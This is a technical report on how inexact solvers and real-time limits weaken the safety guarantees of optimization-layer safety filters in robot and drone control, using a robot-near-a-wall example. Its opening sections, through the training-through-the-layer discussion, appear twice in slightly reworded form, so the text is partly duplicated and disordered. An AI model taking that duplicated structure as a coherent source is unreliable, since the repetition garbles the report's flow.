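# How inexact solvers and real-time limits weaken the safety guarantees of optimization layers

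## What does an optimization layer guarantee, and under what conditions?

An optimization layer is a controller component that outputs the solution to a constrained optimization problem. Engineers add one to a learned controller because a neural network alone does not guarantee safe actions, however well it performed in training. The network (the policy) proposes a *nominal action*, such as a motor speed or a steering angle. The layer computes the closest action that satisfies a set of safety constraints, and the machine carries out that action. An optimization layer used this way is called a *safety filter*.

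The layer repeats the computation in every *control period*, the fixed time between actions, which is often a few tens of milliseconds or less. If the layer gives a correct answer every time, the machine stays safe whatever the policy proposes. But most solvers work by successive approximation, so they stop at a finite accuracy and may not finish within the control period.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) gives a recent example. Its simulated quadrotor earns reward for following a vertical loop that peaks at 3.5 m, but there is a ceiling at 3 m. The layer changes the flight path to keep the quadrotor below the ceiling. In 1,000 test flights for each of ten training runs, the quadrotor never went through the ceiling.

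Some engineers also use "safety filter" for systems that solve no optimization problem. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes one flown on a modified F-16. It mixes the pilot's command with a prepared recovery manoeuvre, giving the manoeuvre more weight as the aircraft nears a limit. It kept the aircraft within every limit in fourteen test scenarios, including some in which the pilot was trying to break them. This design has no solver and so avoids the problems one brings, but Singletary and colleagues say that safety filters more usually solve a convex program, typically a quadratic one.

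### The quadratic program

Write v for the nominal action and u for the action that the machine carries out. Both are vectors with one entry per actuator. The safety filter solves

minimize ½‖u − v‖² over u, subject to Au ≤ b.

Each row of the matrix A, with its entry in b, is one constraint. Some rows are safety constraints, which change each period with the state of the machine, and others are actuator limits. Because the cost is quadratic and the constraints are linear, the problem is a *quadratic program* (QP). It is convex and has exactly one solution whenever all the constraints can be satisfied together.

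An action is *feasible* if it satisfies every constraint, and the problem is feasible if at least one such action exists. For a single constraint aᵀu ≤ b, the *constraint residual* of a returned action u is max(0, aᵀu − b), the amount by which u violates the constraint. Some papers use the opposite sign, so that a positive residual means safe. A constraint is *active* when the solution meets it with equality.

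Any feasible action is safe, although one far from v interferes more than necessary. If the solver returns an action with a positive residual, that action is no longer certified safe, however close it is to the true solution.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) notes that the solution has a formula when there is one constraint and no actuator limits. If v already satisfies the constraint, u = v. Otherwise the filter subtracts a(aᵀv − b)/‖a‖² from v, which moves it straight to the constraint boundary. Larger programs generally need a solver. The programs in Yun and colleagues have only two to four unknowns but 89 to 312 inequalities.

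### Constraints from a barrier function

The constraints have two common sources. One is a *control barrier function* (CBF), a function h of the state x that is nonnegative exactly where the system is safe. The constraint limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary h may drop quickly. At the boundary it may not drop at all. For a machine whose equations of motion are linear in the action, dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, the rate dh/dt is linear in u as well, so the condition becomes one row of the QP. Ames and colleagues state the theorem behind the method: if some action can meet this condition in every state, and the slope of h does not vanish on the boundary, then any sufficiently smooth controller that meets it keeps the system in the safe set for good.

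A small example will serve throughout. A robot is h metres from a wall and u is its speed towards the wall, so dh/dt = −u. Its policy always asks for 1 m/s. Choosing α(h) = 2h turns the barrier condition into

u ≤ 2h.

At half a metre or more the policy gets its 1 m/s. Closer in, the constraint is active and the exact solution is u = 2h. Let the control period be 10 ms, with the speed constant in between. In one period the robot covers 0.01 × 2h metres, which leaves

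h(next) = h − 0.02h = 0.98h.

In each period, the robot covers 2% of the remaining distance. Starting from 50 cm, it is 6.6 cm from the wall after one second and under 1 cm after about two, and it never touches the wall. The answer is the smaller of 1 and 2h, so this problem doesn't need a solver, but it makes the effect of any error in u on the distance easy to see.

For real machines, the hard part is finding h. The distance to the obstacle is often unsuitable, because a machine with limited actuators may be unable to stop within that distance. Yun and colleagues instead use a backup policy that steers the machine to a small region already known to be safe. In every period, they simulate this policy forward from the present state and derive one constraint from each of many points along the simulated path. These constraints account for the hundreds of inequalities. The quadrotor's program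 has 110 rows for a single ceiling and 312 when two walls are added.

### Constraints from a plan

The other common source is *model predictive control* (MPC), which optimizes a plan over a future horizon in every period, applies only its first action, and then plans again. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, made a safety filter out of it. The solver looks for a sequence of N actions such that

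- the plan starts at the present state and follows the model's equations of motion;
- every state and every action on the way is within its limits;
- the last state lies in a terminal set, where a known controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely.

Of all such plans, the filter picks the one whose first action is closest to the nominal action. The objective depends only on that first action, and the rest of the plan shows that a safe continuation exists.

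If the model is linear and the limits are linear inequalities, this problem is also a QP when the distance is squared, but a much larger one. For a quadrotor with ten state variables and four inputs, a 20-step plan has 280 unknowns, compared with four in the barrier-function version. A nonlinear model, the case Wabersich and Zeilinger treat, gives a harder problem that may not be convex.

The extra computation lets the designer check future periods as well as the present one. A barrier constraint applies to the present instant, and it protects the future only if the designer has chosen h well. If a plan is feasible and the model is right, the rest of the plan will still satisfy the constraints in the next period. With a suitable terminal set, this gives *recursive feasibility*, which means that a problem feasible now will also be feasible in every later period.

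### Training through the layer

Engineers can add a safety filter to a finished policy, or they can train the policy with the filter in place. The second option requires the gradients of the layer's output with respect to its inputs. *OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) showed how to compute these gradients for a QP, so that a QP could be used as a layer of a neural network.

The solution of a QP satisfies the KKT conditions. These require that the gradient of the cost and the multiplier-weighted gradients of the active constraints sum to zero, that the solution satisfy the constraints, and that inactive constraints have zero multipliers. Amos and Kolter differentiate the KKT equations at the solution, which yields a linear system for the gradients. Their solver has already factorized essentially the same matrix while solving the QP, so the backward pass adds almost no computation.

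In the wall example, u = v beyond half a metre, so a small change in the policy's proposal changes the action by the same amount, and the gradient is 1. Closer in, u = 2h, so the proposal has no influence on the action and the gradient is 0. With several actuators, the layer blocks changes to the proposal only in the directions in which an active constraint pushes the action.

*Opt-ODENet* (Miao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses this construction with a barrier constraint and also learns α, which in the wall example would mean learning the factor 2. *End-to-end QP-based policies* (Vega, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) trains programs ranging from a simple projection to a full MPC plan, and tests the approach on a real quadrotor.

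Training through the layer improves performance, but the network still depends on the layer for safety. When Yun and colleagues trained their quadrotor policy with the layer and then removed it, the share of safe flights fell from 100% to 0%. When they trained without the layer and added it afterwards, every flight was safe but tracking was 41–45% worse. I think the 0% matters more for anyone deploying such a system, because it means the system has no protection whenever the layer fails to give a correct answer.

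## What does an optimization layer guarantee, and under what conditions?

An optimization layer is a controller component that outputs the solution to a constrained optimization problem. Engineers add one to a learned controller because a neural network alone doesn't guarantee safe actions, however well it did in training. The network (the policy) proposes a *nominal action*, such as a motor speed or a steering angle. The layer computes the closest action that satisfies a set of safety constraints, and the machine carries it out. An optimization layer used this way is called a *safety filter*.

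The layer repeats this computation every *control period*, the fixed time between actions, which is often a few tens of milliseconds or less. If the constraints are sound and the layer returns a correct solution every time, the machine stays safe whatever action the policy proposes. But most solvers work by successive approximation, so they stop at a finite accuracy and can fail to finish within the control period.

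In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026), a simulated quadrotor earns its reward by following a vertical loop that peaks at 3.5 m, but there is a ceiling at 3 m. The optimization layer changes the flight path to keep the quadrotor below the ceiling. Across ten training runs, with 1,000 test flights for each, the quadrotor never went through the ceiling.

Some engineers also use the name "safety filter" for systems that solve no optimization problem. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes flight tests of one on a modified F-16. The filter blends the pilot's command with a prepared recovery manoeuvre, giving the manoeuvre more weight as the aircraft nears a limit. It held every limit in fourteen test scenarios, even when the pilot was trying to break them. This design avoids the problems that come with a solver,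 but Singletary and colleagues say that safety filters more often solve a convex program, typically a quadratic one.

### The quadratic program

Write v for the nominal action and u for the action that the machine carries out. Both are vectors with one entry per actuator. The safety filter solves

minimize ½‖u − v‖² over u, subject to Au ≤ b.

Each row of the matrix A, with its entry in b, is one constraint. The safety constraints change each period with the state of the machine, and actuator limits add more rows. A problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints is a *quadratic program* (QP). This one is convex and has at most one solution.

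An action is *feasible* if it satisfies every constraint, and the problem is feasible if at least one such action exists. For a single constraint aᵀu ≤ b, the *constraint residual* of a returned action u is max(0, aᵀu − b), the amount by which u violates the constraint. Some papers use the opposite sign, so that a positive residual means safe. A constraint is *active* when the solution meets it with equality.

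A feasible action is safe even if it isn't the closest one to v, though a more distant action interferes more than necessary. An action with a positive constraint residual is no longer certified safe, even if it is very close to the true solution.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) notes that there is a formula for the answer when there is one constraint and no actuator limits. If v already satisfies the constraint, u = v. Otherwise the filter subtracts a(aᵀv − b)/‖a‖², which moves v straight to the boundary. Larger programs generally need a solver. Those of Yun and colleagues have only two to four unknowns but 89 to 312 inequalities.

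### Constraints from a barrier function

One common source of constraints is a *control barrier function* (CBF), a function h of the state x that is nonnegative exactly where the system is safe. The constraint limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary h may drop quickly. At the boundary it may not drop at all. For a machine whose equations of motion are linear in the action, dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, the rate dh/dt is linear in u as well, so the condition becomes one row of the QP. Ames and colleagues state the theorem behind the method. If some action can meet this condition in every state, and the slope of h does not vanish on the boundary, then any sufficiently smooth controller that meets it keeps the system in the safe set for good.

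A small example will serve throughout. A robot is h metres from a wall and u is its speed towards the wall, so dh/dt = −u. Its policy always asks for 1 m/s. Choosing α(h) = 2h turns the barrier condition into

u ≤ 2h.

At half a metre or more, the robot moves at the full 1 m/s. Closer in, the constraint is active and the exact solution is u = 2h. Let the control period be 10 ms, with the speed constant in between. In one period the robot covers 0.01 × 2h metres, which leaves

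h(next) = h − 0.02h = 0.98h.

The robot covers 2% of the remaining distance each period. Starting from 50 cm, it is 6.6 cm from the wall after one second and under 1 cm after about two, and it never touches the wall. This problem doesn't need a solver, because the answer is the smaller of 1 and 2h, but the example makes it easy to see how any error in u affects the distance.

For real machines, finding h is the hard part. The distance to the obstacle often fails as a choice of h, because a machine with limited actuators may be unable to stop in the distance it has left. Yun and colleagues address this with a backup policy that steers the machine to a small region already known to be safe. In every period, they simulate the backup policy forward from the present state and derive constraints from many points along the simulated path. This is the source of the hundreds of inequalities. The quadrotor's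 program has 110 rows with a single ceiling and 312 when two walls are added.

### Constraints from a plan

The other common source is *model predictive control* (MPC), which optimizes a plan over a future horizon in every period, applies only its first action, and then plans again. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, made a safety filter out of it. The solver looks for a sequence of N actions such that

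- the plan starts at the present state and follows the model's equations of motion;
- every state and every action on the way is within its limits;
- the last state lies in a terminal set, where a known controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely.

Of these plans, the filter picks one whose first action is as close as possible to the nominal action. The later actions do not affect the objective and are included to show that a safe continuation exists.

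If the model and the limits are linear, this problem is again a QP when the distance is squared, but a much larger one. For a quadrotor with ten state variables and four inputs, a 20-step plan contains 280 numbers, while the barrier-function version has four unknowns. Wabersich and Zeilinger treat nonlinear models, which give a harder problem that may not be convex.

The extra computation lets the layer plan ahead. A barrier constraint applies to the present instant and protects the future only if h is chosen well. With a feasible plan, if the model is correct, the rest of the plan still satisfies the constraints in the next period. With a suitable terminal set, this gives *recursive feasibility*, meaning that a problem feasible now will also be feasible in every later period.

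### Training through the layer

Engineers can add a safety filter to a finished policy or train the policy with the filter in place. Training with the filter requires gradients, which describe how the layer's output changes when its inputs change slightly. *OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) showed how to compute these gradients for a QP, which made it possible to use a QP as a layer of a neural network.

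The solution of a QP satisfies the KKT conditions: the gradient of the objective is balanced by a weighted sum of the constraint gradients, every constraint holds, and inactive constraints have zero weight. Amos and Kolter differentiate these conditions at the solution to get a linear system for the gradients needed for backpropagation. Their solver has already factorized essentially the same matrix to find the solution, so the backward pass takes almost no extra computation.

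In the wall example, u = v beyond half a metre, so a small change in the policy's proposal changes the action by the same amount and the gradient is 1. Closer in, u = 2h, so a small change in the proposal doesn't affect the action and the gradient is 0. With several actuators, the layer blocks changes only in the directions in which an active constraint pushes the action.

*Opt-ODENet* (Miao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses this construction with a barrier constraint and also learns α during training, which in the wall example would be the factor 2. *End-to-end QP-based policies* (Vega, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) trains programs ranging from a simple projection to a full MPC plan, and tests the approach on a real quadrotor.

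Training a policy through the layer improves performance but does not make the network safe on its own. When Yun and colleagues trained their quadrotor policy with the layer and then removed the layer, the share of safe flights fell to 0%. When they added the layer only after training, every flight was safe but tracking was 41–45% worse. The 0% result is probably more important for anyone who deploys such a system, because a policy that has always run with the layer may be quite unfit to fly without it.

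### What the guarantee rests on

The guarantee holds in full when

- at least one feasible action exists;
- the solver returns a feasible action;
- that action reaches the actuators within the control period;
- the constraint, which the layer imposes only once per period, also protects the machine in between;
- the model behind the constraint is right, and so is the measurement of the state.

Whether a feasible action exists depends on the machine and its situation, not on the solver. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives an exact test for a filter with one barrier constraint and a fixed range for each actuator. A feasible action exists exactly when the constraint holds with every actuator set to the end of its range that helps the constraint most. Suppose the robot near the wall can brake at only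 1 m/s², or 0.01 m/s per period. It reaches h = 0.5 at full speed, which the constraint still allows. One period (10 ms) later, h = 0.49 and the limit is 0.98 m/s, but the robot can only slow to 0.99 m/s, so the problem is now infeasible. The standard version of the example avoids this by letting the robot change speed instantly. Designs with a backup policy also prevent this loss of feasibility, because the backup action always satisfies the constraints as long as the machine started in the protected set.

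A solver can also fail on a problem that has a solution. Autenrieb and colleagues ran MATLAB's general-purpose QP solver on 1,920 random feasible problems, and its interior-point method failed on seven, all close to the actuators' limits. A solver error therefore doesn't prove that no feasible action exists. It is worse when the solver reports success but the action has a positive residual. The safety theorem of Yun and colleagues assumes that the constraints are enforced exactly, but their solver declares a problem solved once the residual falls below a tolerance of 0.0001 or 0.0005, and it stops after at most 30 iterations. Their test flights were all safe, but the theorem as stated does not cover inexact enforcement.

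The optimization layer must also finish its computation within each control period. Yun and colleagues report 0.34 ms per decision for a simulated ground vehicle with a 50 ms period, and 0.62 to 0.82 ms for the quadrotor with a 20 ms period. These times are well within the limits, but they were measured on a data-centre graphics card, which a small drone does not carry.

The barrier theorem assumes continuous time, and *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) warns that meeting the barrier condition only at the sampling instants is not sufficient for safety. The robot violates the condition during every period near the wall, because its speed stays at 2h, set from the distance at the start of the period, while the distance shrinks. By the end of a 10 ms period it is about 2% too fast, which is harmless. With a period of 0.6 s, the same rule gives h(next) = −0.2h, and the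 robot hits the wall even with a perfect solver. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) addresses this by constraining the change in h from one sample to the next and adding a margin that grows with the period. The robot doesn't need the margin, because it is always closest to the wall at the end of a period, where the formula already gives 0.98h at 10 ms.

Autenrieb and colleagues tested their filter in a flight simulation with a 10 ms period and a limit of 0.24 radians on the angle of attack. Without the filter, the angle reached 0.41 radians. With it, all 2,200 optimization problems were feasible, the filter changed the command in 1,088 of them, and the angle stayed within the limit at every recorded sample. The researchers do not present this result as proof of safety in continuous time.

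Model and sensor errors are a separate source of failure. If the robot's distance sensor reads 2 cm too far, the layer imposes u ≤ 2(h + 0.02), which still permits 4 cm/s at the moment of contact, even if the solver returns the exact solution on time in every period. For filters that rely on a plan, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail. Barrier functions tolerate such errors somewhat better. Ames and colleagues note that when noise or modelling error pushes the system out of the safe set, the same condition drives it back, though this helps less when the boundary is a wall than when it is a line on the floor. These errors call for better models, better sensors and robust design, because a better solver does not address them. The rest of this report assumes that the model and sensor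 are right, so any collision with the wall comes from the solver or the time limit.

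## Why can a solver that stops early return an unsafe action?

Whenever a safety filter changes the nominal action, the exact solution lies on the boundary of the feasible set, as u = 2h does in the wall example. If the solver stops slightly above this limit, the action is no longer certified, whereas stopping slightly below it only makes the robot a little slow.

A solver approximates the solution in steps called *iterations*, and the estimate after each one is an *iterate*. A *truncated solve* stops before the iterates have converged, usually because the control period is running out. Whether the action it returns is within the limit depends on the method. A solver typically keeps some of the KKT conditions true throughout, such as nonnegative weights on the constraints (the *multipliers*), and works towards the others. A truncated solve is safe if the constraints on the action are among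 the conditions the method maintains.

| Method | When the action satisfies the constraints | What a truncated solve returns |
|---|---|---|
| Primal active-set | once the solver has found a feasible start | after that point, a feasible action |
| Dual active-set | only at the end | an action that still violates some constraint |
| Interior-point, feasible start | at every iterate | a feasible action, some way inside the limit |
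| Interior-point, infeasible start | often only late in the run | possibly an infeasible action |
| Dual gradient | in general only in the limit | usually an infeasible action |
| Operator splitting | in general only in the limit | usually an infeasible action |

### Active-set methods

Usually only a few constraints are active at the solution. Given those constraints in advance, the solver could treat them as equations, drop the rest and solve a single linear system. An *active-set method* searches for this set. It keeps a guess, the *working set*, solves the corresponding linear system, and uses the result to add or remove a constraint.

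A *primal* active-set method starts from a feasible action and stays feasible. It moves towards the solution for its current working set, and if another constraint blocks the way, it stops at that constraint and adds it to the set. In the wall example, it could start from u = 0, move towards the nominal 1 m/s and stop at the limit. The robot could safely carry out any of the iterates.

But the solver first needs a feasible action to start from, and finding one (known as Phase I) can take most of the run. *Large Scale Model Predictive Control with Neural Networks and Primal Active Sets* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) counted the iterations on four MPC problems. On the smallest, with 30 unknowns, a solver with no prior guess needed 1.1 iterations on average to find a feasible plan and 11.4 to find the best one. On the largest, a system of masses and springs with 2,250 unknowns, it needed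 1,074 and 1,612. Stopping the solver during the first two thirds of that run would have returned an infeasible plan. The first feasible plan was also poor, with a cost 193% above the optimum on average. Finding a starting point is easier for many safety filters, because the designer already knows a feasible action, such as stopping the robot.

A *dual* active-set method keeps the multipliers nonnegative and satisfies the constraints on the action only at the end. In a safety filter the multipliers λ determine the action through

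u = v − Aᵀλ,

so each positive multiplier pushes the nominal action back from one constraint. Morton, Arrizabalaga and colleagues (2026), in *ElastiQP*, set out the steps of one iteration:

1. Compute the multipliers that make every constraint in the working set hold with equality.
2. If moving to these values would turn a multiplier negative, stop where the first one reaches zero, drop its constraint from the working set and go back to step 1.
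3. Otherwise compute the action and add the constraint that it violates most. If it violates none, it is the solution.

Without an earlier solution to reuse, the solver starts with all the multipliers at zero, so its first iterate is u = v, the policy's unfiltered proposal.

Suppose the robot is driving into a corner, 0.1 m from each of two walls, where its speed towards each wall must not exceed 0.2 m/s. The policy proposes 1 m/s towards the first wall and 0.8 m/s towards the second. The solver starts at (1, 0.8), adds the first wall's constraint to get (0.2, 0.8), and adds the second to get (0.2, 0.2). If time runs out one iteration early, the robot drives towards the second wall at 0.8 m/s.

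The solver in *A Dual Active-Set Solver for Embedded Quadratic Programming Using Recursive LDL' Updates* (2021) checks the constraints on the action last. By then all the other KKT conditions hold, so the first action that passes is also optimal. A dual solver that stops early therefore has no feasible but suboptimal action to return. Dual methods are popular because they can always start from zero multipliers and need no Phase I. According to *DAOCP* (2026), this is part of the reason they often outperform primal methods. An engineer who picks a solver by its average speed may well choose one that returns unsafe actions when stopped early.

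These solvers do not normally stop early. The generic active-set loop in *On Real-Time Feasibility of High-Rate MPC* (2026) returns a result only when the action is feasible and the multipliers are nonnegative. An engineer who adds a time limit has to decide what the solver should return when it reaches that limit. The latest iterate is the obvious choice, but it may be unsafe.

### Interior-point methods

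An *interior-point method* adds a penalty to the cost that grows without limit as the action approaches a constraint from inside. The solver then reduces the weight μ of the penalty step by step. Optimization texts also call this penalty a barrier function, but it is not a control barrier function: it acts on the iterates inside the solver, not on the motion of the machine. At h = 0.1 m, where the limit is 0.2 m/s, the robot's problem becomes

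minimize ½(u − 1)² − μ log(0.2 − u).

Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − u)(0.2 − u) = μ. The minimizer is u = 0 when μ = 0.2, 0.188 m/s when μ = 0.01, and 0.199 m/s when μ = 0.001. As μ shrinks, the speed rises towards the limit from below, so each of these values is safe.

This version of the method must start from a point strictly inside the constraints. *EIQP* (2025) points out that finding such a point for a general QP means solving a linear program first. Many practical solvers avoid that work by giving each constraint a slack variable s > 0 and requiring Au + s = b only at convergence. The slack stays positive at every iteration, but the equation may not hold until the solver converges, so an action returned early can violate Au ≤ b.

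Suppose such a solver starts at u = 1 and s = 1, so the equation u + s = 0.2 is off by 1.8. A half-length Newton step reduces this error to 0.9, which gives u = 1.1 − s. The action is then feasible only if the slack is at least 0.9, and the method does not ensure this. An engineer therefore needs to know how a solver starts, not just that it is "interior-point", to judge whether its truncated solves are safe.

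### Dual gradient ascent at the wall

A *dual gradient method* also works on the multipliers, but it takes small steps instead of solving a linear system. It raises the multiplier of a violated constraint in proportion to the violation, lowers it where there is slack, and never lets it fall below zero:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Au − b)), with u = v − Aᵀλ.

Here η is the step size. Take the robot at h = 0.1 m again, with η = 0.2 and λ = 0 at the start. The first action is the nominal 1 m/s, which is 0.8 m/s over the limit. The solver raises λ to 0.16, and the speed drops to 0.84 m/s. Each further iteration removes another 20% of the violation, so after k iterations

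u − 0.2 = 0.8 × 0.8ᵏ.

This is about 0.26 m/s after 5 iterations and 0.009 m/s after 20. It never reaches zero.

Another method starts at u = 0 and closes 20% of the remaining gap to the limit in each iteration. It converges at the same rate, but after k iterations u = 0.2(1 − 0.8ᵏ), which is always below the limit. The table gives the speed in m/s that each method would command, including versions that close only 2% of the gap per iteration.

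| Iterations | From outside, 20% | From inside, 20% | From outside, 2% | From inside, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0.462 | 0.134 | 0.923 | 0.019 |
| 20 | 0.209 | 0.198 | 0.734 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.306 | 0.173 |

After 100 iterations, both 20% methods are at 0.200 m/s to three decimals, while the 2% methods are still at 0.306 m/s from outside and 0.173 m/s from inside. After 20 iterations from outside, the 2% method still violates the limit by 0.53 m/s. It needs 221 iterations to reduce the violation to 0.009 m/s, which the 20% method reaches in 20. From inside, the 2% method returns an action that is slower than necessary but still safe.

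The slow rate can come from the choice of units alone. Multiplying both sides of u ≤ 0.2 by 0.316 leaves the limit unchanged, but with η = 0.2 each iteration now removes only 2% of the violation, because the rate depends on the square of the coefficient. With one constraint, the engineer could increase η to compensate. In a program with many constraints, a single step size is usually used for all of them, and the iterations diverge if it is too large. Constraints with large coefficients therefore require a small step, which makes the others converge slowly. Nearly parallel constraints can also slow convergence, even when the scaling is good.

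Suppose the solver restarts from λ = 0 in every period and always stops after k iterations. The robot's speed is then

u = 2h + 0.8ᵏ(1 − 2h),

which is still 0.8ᵏ m/s at the moment of contact. With 5 iterations, the robot hits the wall about a quarter of a second after passing h = 0.1 m, at 0.33 m/s. With 20 it takes about 1.5 seconds and makes contact at 1.2 cm/s. More iterations make the collision gentler and later, but no finite number prevents it unless the designer also changes the constraint.

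When the solver stops early, the size of the violation also depends on the speed the policy proposes. At h = 0.1 m, the violation remaining after k iterations is 0.8ᵏ(v − 0.2), where v is the proposed speed. If the policy malfunctions and proposes 10 m/s, the robot is still 0.11 m/s over the limit after 20 iterations, compared with 0.009 m/s for a proposal of 1 m/s. An exact layer would return 0.2 m/s in both cases. This undermines the layer's main purpose, because stopping early leaves the largest violations when the policy proposes the most unsafe speeds.

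### Operator splitting and Πnet

*Operator splitting* replaces one hard problem with two easy ones and alternates between solving them. *OSQP* (2017) classifies it as a first-order method, which uses only gradient information about the cost. Such methods reach medium accuracy within a few iterations, according to *An Improved Primal-Dual Interior Point Solver for Model Predictive Control* (2017), while active-set and interior-point methods are better suited to high accuracy.

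Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025), in *Πnet*, built a neural-network layer on this idea. The network produces a raw output, and the layer projects it onto a convex set of allowed outputs, as a safety filter does with a nominal action. For linear constraints, they write the inequalities as bounds on a vector Cy and give that vector its own variable, w. This produces two simple sets:

- the pairs (y, w) that satisfy the equality constraints and w = Cy;
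- the pairs in which w is within its bounds.

Projecting onto the first set takes a matrix multiplication, and projecting onto the second only means clipping w. The layer has to find a point in both sets that is as close as possible to the raw output. It uses the Douglas–Rachford algorithm, which keeps a running vector s and repeats three steps:

1. Project s onto the first set. Call the result z.
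2. Form 2z − s. Take a weighted average of its y part and the raw output, and clip its w part to the bounds. Call the result t.
3. Add a multiple ω of t − z to s.

After a fixed number of iterations, the layer returns the y part of z. Because z comes from step 1, it satisfies the equality constraints at every iteration. It may still violate the inequalities, because only t respects the bounds, and z and t agree only in the limit. In an MPC problem, the equalities are typically the equations of motion, so a truncated solve can return a plan that satisfies those equations but passes through a wall.

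The robot's problem is small enough to work by hand. Let the raw output be 1 m/s and the bound 0.2 m/s, give the two terms in step 2 equal weight, set ω = 1 and start with both entries of s at 1. The first z is 1. Clipping changes the second entry of s to 0.2, so the next z is the average of 1 and 0.2, which is 0.6. The layer's successive outputs are

1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25, …

The violation halves with each iteration but never reaches zero. Starting from a safe point does not prevent a violation. When both entries of s start at 0, the outputs are 0, 0.25, 0.35, 0.34 and 0.30, so the action is unsafe from the second iteration on.

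Grontas and colleagues measured the violation on 100 test problems from a benchmark with 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities. They plotted it, along with the worst case, against the number of iterations. It fell to about 0.00001 within what they describe as very few iterations. This fits the theory for linear constraints, where the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per iteration, so each further decimal place takes about the same number of iterations. For general convex constraints, the error after k iterations typically falls only in proportion to 1/k, so each further decimal place takes ten times as many iterations.

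Constraint scaling affects how fast the layer runs. Grontas and colleagues tested three configurations on a version of the benchmark with 1,000 variables, using a desktop machine with a high-end graphics card. With rescaled constraints and tuned parameters, the layer ran 50 iterations and took 6.3 ms per problem. With default settings and no rescaling, it ran 100 iterations and took 8.0 ms. With tuned parameters but no rescaling, it ran 350 iterations and took 14.1 ms. The rescaled version also had much lower constraint violations than the default.

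### Changing the number of iterations after training

An engineer may train a policy with one iteration count and deploy it with another, for example because the robot's computer is slower. Grontas and colleagues tested this on a network they trained with 50 iterations. With more iterations at test time, constraint violation gradually fell and solution quality stayed the same. They report that slightly fewer iterations often work too and save time. With only 2 iterations, both violation and solution quality got worse because the output was no longer close to the projection.

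The network still works when the solver runs extra iterations because of how the layer computes gradients. Πnet treats its last iterate as if it had converged and differentiates the equations that hold at convergence. The network therefore learns to work with the exact projection, and more iterations bring the layer's output closer to that projection.

The alternative is to *unroll* the solver, which means differentiating through each iteration it ran. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a filter whose constraints are learned. They found that a few iterations, such as 10, were enough for good performance. In simulations of a cart balancing a pole, the filter had no violations at any noise level tested. A conventional predictive filter failed at the highest level because its solver reported the problem infeasible.

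Yin and colleagues also give a test that can certify the trained filter as safe for a linear system. The test assumes that the solver returns the exact optimum of the learned QP, so they suggest running it to convergence in deployment. But training adjusted the constraints to make the truncated output good, and the converged output may be quite different. Good behaviour after 10 iterations is therefore weak evidence that the certified controller will behave well, and the certificate does not cover the 10-iteration controller. A designer who wants both a certificate and good tested behaviour would have to certify and test the controller at the same iteration count.

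In the wall example, the gradient through the exact layer is 0 near the wall, but after five dual gradient iterations it is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. A policy rewarded for speed can exploit this by proposing about 1.1 m/s at h = 0.1 m to get 0.5 m/s. Running the solver to convergence would bring the speed back to 0.2 m/s, which is safe but not what the policy trained for. Cutting the solver to two iterations would raise the speed to nearly 0.8 m/s.

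### HardNet++ and nonlinear constraints

Πnet needs a convex set of allowed outputs. The region outside an obstacle is not convex, and nonlinear equations of motion do not give a convex set either. Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, handle such constraints by repeatedly replacing them with linear approximations. Let r(y) be the vector of violations, with zeros for the constraints that hold, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of all the constraints. Each iteration makes the correction

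y ← y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹ r(y).

The constant ε > 0 damps the step, because a linear approximation is reliable only near the current iterate. Damping also lets the iterates cross the boundaries of constraints that already hold, which is sometimes the only way to reach the feasible set. In the wall example, J = 1, and with ε = 1 each iteration halves the violation, so the speed again approaches the limit from above.

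Goertzen and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for V = ½‖r(y)‖², which measures the total violation. It assumes that

- the slope of V changes at a limited rate, L;
- the slope is never too small while V is positive, in the sense that ½‖∇V‖² ≥ μV for some μ > 0;
- the constraints change at a limited rate, G.

If a feasible point exists and ε > L/2, then after k iterations

V ≤ (1 − 2μc)ᵏ V₀,

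where V₀ is the initial value and c is a positive number that depends on ε, L and G. The bound shrinks towards zero geometrically. In the wall example L, μ and G are all 1, and with ε = 1 the factor is 0.25, which matches the halving of the violation exactly.

The second assumption is strong for obstacles. The obstacle in their experiment is an ellipse centred at the origin, where the constraint has zero slope. If a planned position is exactly there and the plan satisfies every other constraint, the correction is zero and the plan stays inside the obstacle however many corrections are applied. A network would rarely output that exact point, but the first corrections are small near it.

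The experiment is a planning problem for a simple wheeled vehicle, with 50 variables and 80 constraints. The layer ran 500 iterations for each of 100 starting positions. Goertzen and colleagues compared the layer with a network trained only with a penalty for violations and with DC3, an earlier method that solves the equalities exactly and reduces inequality violations by gradient steps.

| | HardNet++ | DC3 | Penalty only |
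|---|---|---|---|
| Largest violation, equations of motion | 0.058 | 0 | 0.209 |
| Largest violation, action limits | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.109 |
| Largest violation, obstacle | 0.006 | 0.066 | 0.045 |
| Average cost above the optimum | 1.4% | 13.6% | 24.8% |

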